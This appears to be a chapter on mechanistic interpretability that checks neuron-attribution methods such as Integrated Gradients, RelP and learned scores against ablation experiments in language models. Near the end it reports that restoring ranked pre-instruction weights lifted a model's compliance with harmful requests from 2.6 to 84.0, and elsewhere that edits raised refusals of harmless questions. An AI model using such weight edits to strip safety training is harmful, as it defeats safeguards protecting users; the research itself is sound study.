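| Category of harmful prompt | Refusals without LRP's rows | Refusals without random rows from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

These gaps are large enough to show that the particular rows matter. In the hate category, the comparison with random deletion slightly overstates the effect, because the unedited model refused 49% of those prompts and random deletion lowered that rate. The gain is about 33 points over the unedited model, compared with 54 over random deletion. Eswar and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best of 36 settings by its refusal rate on the test prompts, which would inflate the figures a little.

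Deleting the rows IG ranked highest led the model to refuse 84% of hate prompts and 84% of crime prompts, but this test had no layer-matched control. Deleting the rows with the highest mean activation had the wrong effect, lowering refusals on hate prompts from 49% to 12%.

The edits also had side effects. With the attribution methods, the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound harmful rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The deleted rows evidently do more than hold back refusals, because deleting them also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The edits for hate and crime lowered it by 22 to 34 points from 51%. For the medical and legal categories, the LRP edits required deleting 10% of all rows, and accuracy fell to zero.

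### Unstable rankings that lead to working edits

In the Gemma 4 study by Lazaridis and colleagues, by contrast, gradient × activation rankings barely agreed from one repetition loop to the next, yet edits based on those rankings removed most of the loops. The team tried many edits on eight prompts and kept the ones that removed loops without lowering scores on general benchmarks.

The final edits silenced three neurons in E4B and 1,062 in 31B. The E2B edit reversed the sign of one neuron's output and tripled another's. The 26B model sends each token to a few of its many "experts", which are separate blocks of MLP neurons. Its edit masked three of 3,840 experts. These were found by comparing how often the model used each expert before and during a loop, so this edit involved no gradient scores.

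They then froze the edits and tested them on six other prompts with new random seeds. For comparison, they made five random edits to each model, matched for layer, size and type of change:

| Model | Loops before the edit (of 96) | Loops after the edit | Average loops after a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
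| Total (of 384) | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

Random edits would have brought the total from 46 to about 33, so roughly a third of the improvement does not depend on knowing which neurons to change. The chosen edit beat all five random edits in E4B, in E2B with reasoning off and in 31B with reasoning on. In 26B it did no better than random. Five random edits are a weak comparison, because another random edit would have a one-in-six chance of beating all of them.

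The random edits were also at a disadvantage because the chosen edits were the best found in a long search, and no such search was done for the random ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the search. A fairer control would try the same number of random sets on the original eight prompts and use the best one in the comparison.

The test prompts were also close to the ones used in the search. Four of the six were rewordings of prompts known to cause loops, and every loop occurred on those four. Allowing for the small number of prompts, Lazaridis and colleagues estimate that the edits reduced looping by 8.9 percentage points overall, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each model on its own includes zero.

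Their single-neuron edit shows why edits must be tested on new prompts and seeds. Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops in the 128 answers used for the search. On the new prompts, it only reduced loops from six to four, because it prevented five but caused three others. The two-neuron edit was better at preventing loops, but the model's lists covered 70% of the correct items instead of 80%.

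Stability matters less in this kind of work because the researchers test every candidate and can discard those that aren't useful. The ranking only has to place some useful neurons near the top. Stability matters much more when researchers treat the top of the list as a description of how the model works.

### Silencing "truth neurons" and legal neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues silenced the neurons that their IG procedure linked to truthful answers, and compared the effect with that of silencing the same number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, the dataset they used to find the neurons, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

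| Model | Neurons silenced | TruthfulQA, unedited | TruthfulQA, random neurons silenced | TruthfulQA, truth neurons silenced | MMLU, before and after silencing truth neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% | 62.1%, 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% | 51.9%, 44.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 50.8%, 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% | 61.3%, 53.9% |
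| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% | 45.2%, 44.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% | 58.7%, 55.7% |

Random neurons made almost no difference, so the selected ones matter for this task. The evidence that they represent truth is weaker. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In four of the six models, accuracy settled within a point of that level, as would happen if the model could no longer match answers to the labels A and B. Only Llama 3.1 8B fell well below 50%, as would happen if it had come to prefer false answers.

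The results for OLMo 2 7B support the same conclusion. Silencing its truth neurons lowered its score by 1.4 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on MMLU. Silencing neurons specific to truthfulness should not do most of its damage on a general knowledge test. The researchers did not test the effect of silencing random neurons on MMLU or on TriviaQA, where silencing truth neurons lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 11.3 points.

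The TruthfulQA test was not fully held out. The researchers adjusted the selection threshold until silencing the neurons lowered accuracy, and they appear to have measured accuracy on the whole dataset, including the half used to select the neurons. Their significance tests compare ten runs with the answers in different orders, so they do not account for variation between questions.

Onami and colleagues did keep separate test questions in their study of legal reasoning. They used gradient × activation rather than full IG, and silenced the top 0.5% of units for each of seven tasks in seven models. The score on the same task fell below 5% in 45 of the 49 model-task combinations, while silencing random units usually left the model able to do the task.

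However, a model that scores near zero on PIQA has probably stopped giving answers in a form that the test accepts. PIQA offers two options, so a model that had lost its physical common sense but still answered would get about half the questions right. Some of the unedited models already had this problem. GPT-OSS-20B began at 11% on PIQA and rose to 23% when Onami and colleagues silenced its top units, and Qwen3-8B rose from 14% to 44% on the Swiss law questions when they silenced random units.

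Their cross-task comparison is more informative, because the top units for another task also have high scores. In the two Qwen3 models, silencing the top units for almost any task ruined performance on nearly all seven. In Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, the damage was mostly confined to the task used to select the units. When the researchers excluded units that ranked highly for all seven tasks, the damage was mostly confined to that task in the Qwen3 models too. Some of the remaining units therefore seem to be specific to a task or its format.

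The effect also depends on how many units are silenced. In the two models whose results are plotted in the main text, silencing up to about 100 of the top units did little, and accuracy fell clearly only as the number rose from about 100 to 1,000. A successful test with several thousand units is therefore not evidence that the first hundred are ranked in the right order.

### Comparing scores with measured effects

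Silencing a set of neurons together tests the list as a whole but not the individual scores. To test the scores, some researchers have changed one unit at a time and compared each unit's effect with its score.

In an early example, *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga changed the activations of random MLP neurons in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In three BERT models and three Llama 2 models, most neurons had an almost linear effect for changes of up to 2 in either direction. They then compared the slope of each line with the gradient from an ordinary backward pass. The sizes had an average correlation of 0.961, but with the signs included the correlation was −0.429. They concluded that gradients predict the size of an effect much better than its direction.

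The mismatch in direction is puzzling because a gradient is the slope for very small changes. If the effect is linear, the slope and the gradient should have the same sign. Zhao and colleagues propose a correction that suggests an explanation. They multiply each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation, which raises the correlation to between 0.81 and 1.00.

That correction would be needed if the experiment had counted a change as positive when it moved the activation away from zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.5 and a gradient of 0.2. Moving the activation away from zero to −0.6 lowers the output by 0.02. If that move is counted as a change of +0.1, the measured slope is −0.2, even though the gradient is correct. The study is therefore weak evidence that gradients get the direction wrong.

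IG scores correlated with the same slopes at 0.54 to 0.86. A perfect match would be surprising, since IG scores also depend on how far the activation is from the baseline. A neuron with a steep slope but an activation close to zero gets a low IG score, which is appropriate if the question is what happens when someone sets the neuron to zero.

The choice of baseline can greatly affect how well attribution scores match the measured effects of interventions. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a network whose wiring follows the visual system of a fruit fly. It has only 604 classes of connection, so Dhawan could intervene on every one. The main intervention replaced a connection's signal with its average over other moving images. Dhawan then compared the measured effects with scores from edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient. The Spearman correlation was 0.126 with a baseline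 of zero and 0.872 with the average signal as the baseline, which matches the intervention.

The reason is the same as for the two neurons scored on "The parents" and "The parent". A connection with a large but nearly constant signal scores highly with a zero baseline, even though replacing the signal with its average barely changes the output.

The mismatched score still ranked a connection with a large effect above one without a large effect about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched score. The mismatch therefore probably worsened the ranking mostly among connections with little effect. Matching the baseline also improved IG, but by less. These results come from a small vision network, but the same reasoning applies to a study that ranks a language model's neurons with a zero baseline and then replaces them with their means.

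Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, checked IG scores against ablation in Gemma 4 E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained a small module that edits the model's running vector at each token, so that the model responds as if a user's suggestion had been added to the prompt or removed from it. They used IG to score these edits, one per token, rather than neurons. In each text, they removed the five edits with the largest IG scores and five random ones, one at a time. The median Spearman correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Using only the size of the edit, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.53, so IG added useful information.

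Mixing high-scoring and random edits makes a high correlation easier to reach. If all five high-scoring edits had larger effects than all five random ones, but the order within each group was arbitrary, the expected correlation would be 0.76. The results are therefore compatible with a score that is high for the important edits but can't be used to rank them. Some disagreement between the scores and the ablation effects is also inevitable, because the IG path changes all the edits together while the ablation removes one at a time.

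### Why several different sets can pass

In the refusal experiment, the top 1% of rows for IG and the top 1% for LRP both produced refusals, although the two sets had little overlap. Their Jaccard index was 0.03 to 0.06, against about 0.005 for random sets. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low overlap, because changing the method altered the list far more than changing the kind of harm did. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's rows for hate and for crime had an index of 0.445, although the harmful prompts were different, while LRP's and IG's rows for hate had an index of 0.049.

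Redundancy can produce this pattern. Suppose a model prefers one answer by a logit difference of 2.0, with 1,000 neurons each adding 0.02 to the difference and the rest of the model subtracting 18. Silencing any 100 of the 1,000 removes the preference. If two methods each pick 100 of them roughly at random, the two lists share about 10 neurons, a Jaccard index of about 0.05, yet both pass the test. A random control fails because 100 neurons drawn from all of Llama 3.1 8B would usually include none of the 1,000.

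The same reasoning gives a rough size for the pool of useful rows in the refusal experiment. If each method draws 1% of the model's rows at random from a common pool, an index of 0.05 implies that the pool contains about a tenth of the model's rows. The pool can't be every row in the right layers, because random rows from those layers did not produce refusals. Eswar and colleagues did not test whether any one set is necessary.

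Redundancy can also keep a behaviour going after well-chosen neurons are silenced. When Lazaridis and colleagues silenced the three neurons in one layer of E2B that most promoted loops, the number of loops fell from 13 to 4. The answers that still looped got stuck on various constellation names, and the researchers infer that other neurons in the layer had kept the loops going. Silencing a neuron removes only its own push towards the loop. Reversing the strongest neuron made it push against the others, and the loops on those prompts stopped.

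More groups of neurons pass a test when its pass mark is lenient. Dhawan searched the fly network for small groups of cell types that could reproduce its response to motion. The search succeeded in only 25 of 50 copies trained for the same task, and the groups differed between copies. Of six groups that Dhawan examined more closely, only two still passed when the response also had to be neither too weak nor too strong.

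Researchers can test for redundancy by silencing the first set, ranking the remaining neurons again, and taking a second set of the same size. They then silence the second set alone, and both sets together. If each set lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and the two together lower it by 2.0, the sets make separate contributions. If each lowers it by 0.1 and the two together lower it by 2.0, each set is a backup for the other, and researchers who tested only one set would have dismissed it.

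Any set of neurons that passes the test on new prompts is enough to change the behaviour, even if its Jaccard index with another list is low. Explaining the behaviour also requires finding the other sets that pass.

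## How Integrated Gradients compares with other attribution methods

IG is one of several scores for ranking neurons, and many of the others need less computation. Relevance patching (RelP) found smaller circuits than IG on grammar tasks, using a tenth as many backward passes. On arithmetic, IG was much better than a single gradient at finding small sets of neurons. A newer method that learns its scores does much better than IG on one measure and about as well on another.

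### How relevance patching works

IG evaluates the gradient at several points, but RelP needs only one gradient because it replaces the model with a linear approximation around the prompt. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual neurons. They developed the method at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025) and use that group's name for it.

RelP runs the model on the prompt as usual, then treats three quantities as constants during the backward pass:

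- **The size of the running vector.** The model divides this vector by a measure of its size before each block. RelP freezes the divisor.
- **The switch inside SiLU.** SiLU(z) equals z × σ(z), where σ(z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP freezes σ(z).
- **The attention weights.** An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different token positions. RelP freezes the weights.

With these quantities frozen, normalisation and attention are linear. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so a single gradient gives exactly the same score as IG.

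The gated MLP needs one more correction, because it multiplies two terms that both depend on the incoming vector x. Suppose g · x = 2, u · x = 3 and the frozen switch is 0.88. The neuron's activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Doubling x would quadruple the activation, so multiplying x by the gradient gives 10.56, twice the correct total. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such terms. Without this half rule, credit would double each time it passed through an MLP, and after ten MLPs it would be 1,024 times too large. Arora and colleagues prove that, with the half rule, RelP satisfies completeness without any integration steps.

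RelP freezes the attention weights, so its attribution scores leave out any effect a neuron has on the answer by changing which positions a later attention head attends to.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with IG on the grammar task described earlier, with the same 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each sentence type. IG used 10 backward passes and RelP used one.

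They judged each set of neurons by two numbers. Let m(C) be the average logit difference when only the neurons in set C keep their own activations and the rest take their mean values. Let m(all) be the logit difference in the intact model and m(none) the value when every neuron takes its mean. Faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

If the intact model's logit difference is 2.5, the fully ablated model's is 0.1, and keeping only the selected neurons gives 2.26, faithfulness is (2.26 − 0.1)/(2.5 − 0.1) = 0.9. Circuit completeness uses the same formula but ablates the selected neurons and keeps the others. It is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0.

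With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting each token position separately) were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. IG needed more neurons to do as well. RelP also did better when the researchers gave the methods single prompts instead of pairs, and when they ablated neurons by setting them to zero instead of to their means.

The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from IG itself and how much from its settings. IG used the end-point rule with 10 steps, which can leave a sizeable integration error, as the chapter on integration steps showed. The midpoint rule might have narrowed the gap with the same amount of compute.

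IG's top neurons were still plausible. On prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" were in layers 12 to 25 and included one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to choose between "have" and "has", most of the top neurons were in later layers. One in layer 29 is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch.

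Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons. They started with the top 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible connections per example. Keeping the top 100,000 or so connections as ranked by RelP gave a faithfulness above 80%. IG with 10 steps did worse than RelP no matter how many connections were kept. The best version of RelP blocked gradients through the MLPs between the two neurons, so it measured only the direct effect of one neuron on the other.

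### Circuits for single questions

In a second study, Arora and colleagues used RelP to trace how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers 50 questions about state capitals. They traced a separate circuit for each question, so N was 1. After removing 12 neurons by hand, they kept every remaining neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.

For the question about the state containing Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. Multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

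The changes matched the groups' supposed roles, which is good evidence that RelP found neurons the model uses for this question. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and picked a factor for each group, so the result does not show how well RelP ranked the other 234. They also did not repeat the study with IG.

### Connections between heads and MLPs

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a standard set of tests for methods that find circuits. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on its tasks for Llama 3.1 and took the other results from the benchmark's own paper. The units in these tests are connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the results provide little evidence about ranking neurons.

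The error in the table is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 as the circuit grows from no connections to all of them, so zero is a perfect score.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching (one gradient) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
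| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

All four methods were almost perfect on the first two tasks, so their ranking depends on the other three. On those, IG was no better than a single gradient, and IG-activations was much worse on the science questions. RelP tied for first place, but its result is slightly inflated because its row shows the best of several variants.

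### Learning the scores

IG and RelP calculate scores from a formula. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn them by trial and error. Each unit starts with a score of zero, and the method then repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Pick a pair of contrasting prompts and a random number k of units to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting higher weights.
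3. Replace each unit's activation with a blend of its own value and its value on the contrasting prompt, according to its weight.
4. Measure the logit difference and adjust the scores in the direction that would increase it.

Suppose four units have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2, and k is 2. Their weights are 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12. The first unit keeps most of its own activation, and the last takes most of its value from the contrasting prompt. Because k changes at every step, the method learns one ranking that should work for sets of any size.

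The learned method is closely related to IG. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the first step of its simplest version changes the scores, on average, in proportion to a form of IG that gives extra weight to the middle of the path. After that step, the learned method gradually concentrates on what a unit adds when the higher-ranked units are present and the lower-ranked ones are mostly replaced, whereas IG moves all units along the path together. The learned method's scores are neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them.

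The researchers tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on four types of agreement sentence and four kinds of arithmetic, including sums with months and weekdays. They treated each neuron at each token position as a separate unit, and used two measures. Average faithfulness covers sets from 0.1% of all units to 100%, with large sets counting most. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the right answer still beats the wrong one, averaged so that going from 100 units to 1,000 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. It therefore rewards methods that find small sets. These are averages of the results for each task:

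| Method | Average faithfulness, all tasks | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, standard | 6.2 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka, trained mostly on small sets | 3.9 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| AttnLRP | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Random order | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

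Here, gradient × input gives the same score as attribution patching. AttnLRP is related to RelP but also passes credit through the attention weights.

The standard version of Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest average faithfulness, but its score of 6.2 means that the logit difference was typically about six times as large as in the intact model. The method keeps neurons that favour the right answer and drops those that work against it, which is useful for strengthening a behaviour but less so for explaining how the model normally produces it. It also has an advantage on this measure because it trains on the same logit difference under nearly the same kind of ablation.

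The results are closer on compactness, where IG beats the standard version and comes within 0.02 of the version trained mostly on small sets. Averaging the gradient along a path also helped here. A single gradient was only slightly worse than IG on agreement, but on arithmetic it scored 0.34 against IG's 0.52.

IG and Expected Gradients had almost identical results. IG used up to 500 prompts with 10 steps each, and Expected Gradients used up to 5,000 prompts with one random point each. If a task had fewer prompts than a method's limit, the method used all of them. One random point per prompt was therefore enough to match IG, as the earlier calculation with 3,000 gradient passes suggested.

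Matryoshka attribution with learning switched off scored about the same as IG on both measures, so its gain in faithfulness comes from updating the scores, not from the blended activations alone.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues also found that learned scores were much better than Expected Gradients at separating the weights behind refusals from those behind other abilities. They ranked rows of weight matrices by how much each row contributed to safety training's effect on refusals, then restored the top 1% of weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training. With the learned ranking, the model's score for complying with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a test of following instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7. With Expected Gradients, the compliance score rose to 59.5 and the instruction score fell to 47.5.

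### Different units, different winners

The methods rank differently when the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On 12 combinations of model and task, average faithfulness was 2.06 for Matryoshka attribution, 1.31 for Expected Gradients, 1.30 for IG with 10 steps, 0.72 for RelP and 0.46 for gradient × input.

RelP's poor result here seems to conflict with its success on neurons and on connections. RelP freezes the attention weights, which may partly explain the result. AttnLRP, which does not freeze them, scored 1.32. Letting ordinary gradients through the attention weights, with the rest of RelP unchanged, raised its score only to 0.85, so how a method passes credit through attention also matters. Freezing the weights may do less harm on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts in a pair have the same structure and differ in one word.

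Arora, Acharya and colleagues did not include RelP in their neuron tests. Among these studies, only the agreement experiment directly compares RelP and IG on neurons, and it covers one kind of grammar.

### Recovering known neurons

We can also compare methods by checking whether they find neurons that researchers have already identified. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses to add numbers. They learned which directions in the model's activations carry the sum, then selected neurons whose outgoing vectors point in those directions.

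*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tested whether gradient × activation, which is far simpler, would find the same neurons. It averaged the scores over 256 prompts for each of four tasks and took the top 40 neurons in the layer:

| Task | Known neurons found in the top 40 |
|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
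| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

Choosing 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons at random would find about 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so these results are far above chance. However, the test was easier than a normal search because the layer was known in advance. It also does not show what the other neurons in the top 40 do. The 23 such neurons for addition could be false positives or neurons that the earlier study missed.

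The same study compared eight scores on a broader task. It listed the top five neurons per layer for each of a million prompts, looked for groups that kept appearing together, and tested them by ablation. It then measured the percentage of other prompts for which a group could account for what at least one layer did. Gradient × activation reached 9.9%, gradients alone 6.3%, and three scores based only on activations 2.5% to 2.7%. Groups with their members shuffled reached 2.9%, so activations alone were no better than chance. Changing the metric to the log probability of the actual next token, or to the margin between the top two predictions, lowered the 9.9% only to 8.9% or 8.7%. The eight scores did not include IG or RACE.

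### Neurons that a single gradient misses

Gradient × activation missed 11 of the 28 addition neurons. In the 2024 paper that introduced a corrected method called AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues described two reasons why a single gradient can miss units with a large effect.

The first reason is saturation in attention. If a head gives 99.9% of its weight to one token, a small change in a unit that helps set that weight has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the unit's activation completely could still move the weight to another token.

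The second is cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.60 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.40. If the gradient estimates the reduction as 0.98 instead of 0.60, the estimated total is only 0.02, and the unit drops down the ranking. AtP* addresses saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly. It addresses cancellation by computing the gradient several times, blocking a different layer each time, so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel in all of the computations.

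IG can help with saturation because its path usually passes through points where the attention weights are less extreme. It does not help with cancellation in the same way, because it still adds the direct and indirect effects before averaging.

These corrections matter more for some tasks than for others. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested whole heads and blocks, AtP* scored within 0.03 of the uncorrected method on all eight combinations of model and task where they ran both.

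### What agreement between methods can establish

Different methods often pick many of the same neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) that neuron-ranking methods shared over 60% of their top neurons. They treated agreement as a kind of vote, assuming that neurons chosen by several methods carry more important information. The methods they compared were designed to find neurons that encode a linguistic property, such as part of speech, so the figure does not apply directly to scores that attribute a model's output to its neurons.

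Agreement between methods is good evidence that a ranking does not depend on one method's quirks or on a programming error. The evidence is stronger when the methods make different assumptions, as in the recovery of the addition neurons. But IG, Expected Gradients and gradient × activation all use gradients of the same metric, usually with the same baseline and prompts. If a zero baseline favours neurons that are active on any text, all three methods will favour those neurons, and a vote among them would not correct the mistake.

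A better attribution method may agree less with IG. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained their scores in small steps, the neuron rankings stayed close to IG's. Larger steps produced rankings that differed more from IG's and did better on the ablation tests.

Nor does disagreement always mean that one method is wrong. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". With nearly all other neurons in their layers silenced, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using KL divergence:

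| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A method that removes one neuron at a time would score all six near zero, while a method that keeps only one at a time would score the strongest far above zero. Both measurements are correct, because the first method measures the effect of removing a neuron when the others remain and the second measures the effect of a neuron on its own.

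Agreement on the same prompts also doesn't show whether there are enough prompts. If two methods score the same 10 prompts, oddities in those prompts can make the rankings agree even when 10 other prompts would give a different list. It is fairer to split the prompts into two halves and apply each method to each half. Suppose IG's top-100 sets from the two halves have a Jaccard index of 0.50. If the index between IG on one half and RelP on the other is 0.45, the methods agree almost as well as sampling noise allows. If it is 0.10, and RelP's top-100 sets from the two halves agree well with each other, the methods are measuring different things.

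### Whether benchmarks vary the number of inputs

None of these comparisons tests how the methods' rankings change with N. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs for every sentence type. Arora, Acharya and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts for the gradient methods in their tests on whole heads and blocks. The number depended on the task, but they did not vary it within a task.

Average faithfulness for IG rose from 0.82 with 5 integration steps to 1.30 with 10, but didn't improve further with 30 (1.29). Five steps were clearly too few on the names test in Qwen2.5 0.5B, where faithfulness was 0.25, about the level of a random order, compared with 1.37 with 10 steps.

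They also trained Matryoshka attribution with three random seeds. Faithfulness averaged over all 12 combinations had a standard deviation of only 0.04 across seeds, but for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions, the standard deviation was 0.43, with a mean of 2.50. These figures measure how well the rankings performed, so they don't show whether different seeds produced similar rankings.

The ranking of the methods could change with fewer prompts, because a learned method can overfit a small training set and a gradient that varies a lot between prompts has to be averaged over more of them. A benchmark could test this by running every method on 10, 30, 100 and 300 prompts and reporting each method's performance and the overlap between its top-k sets from separate draws of prompts.
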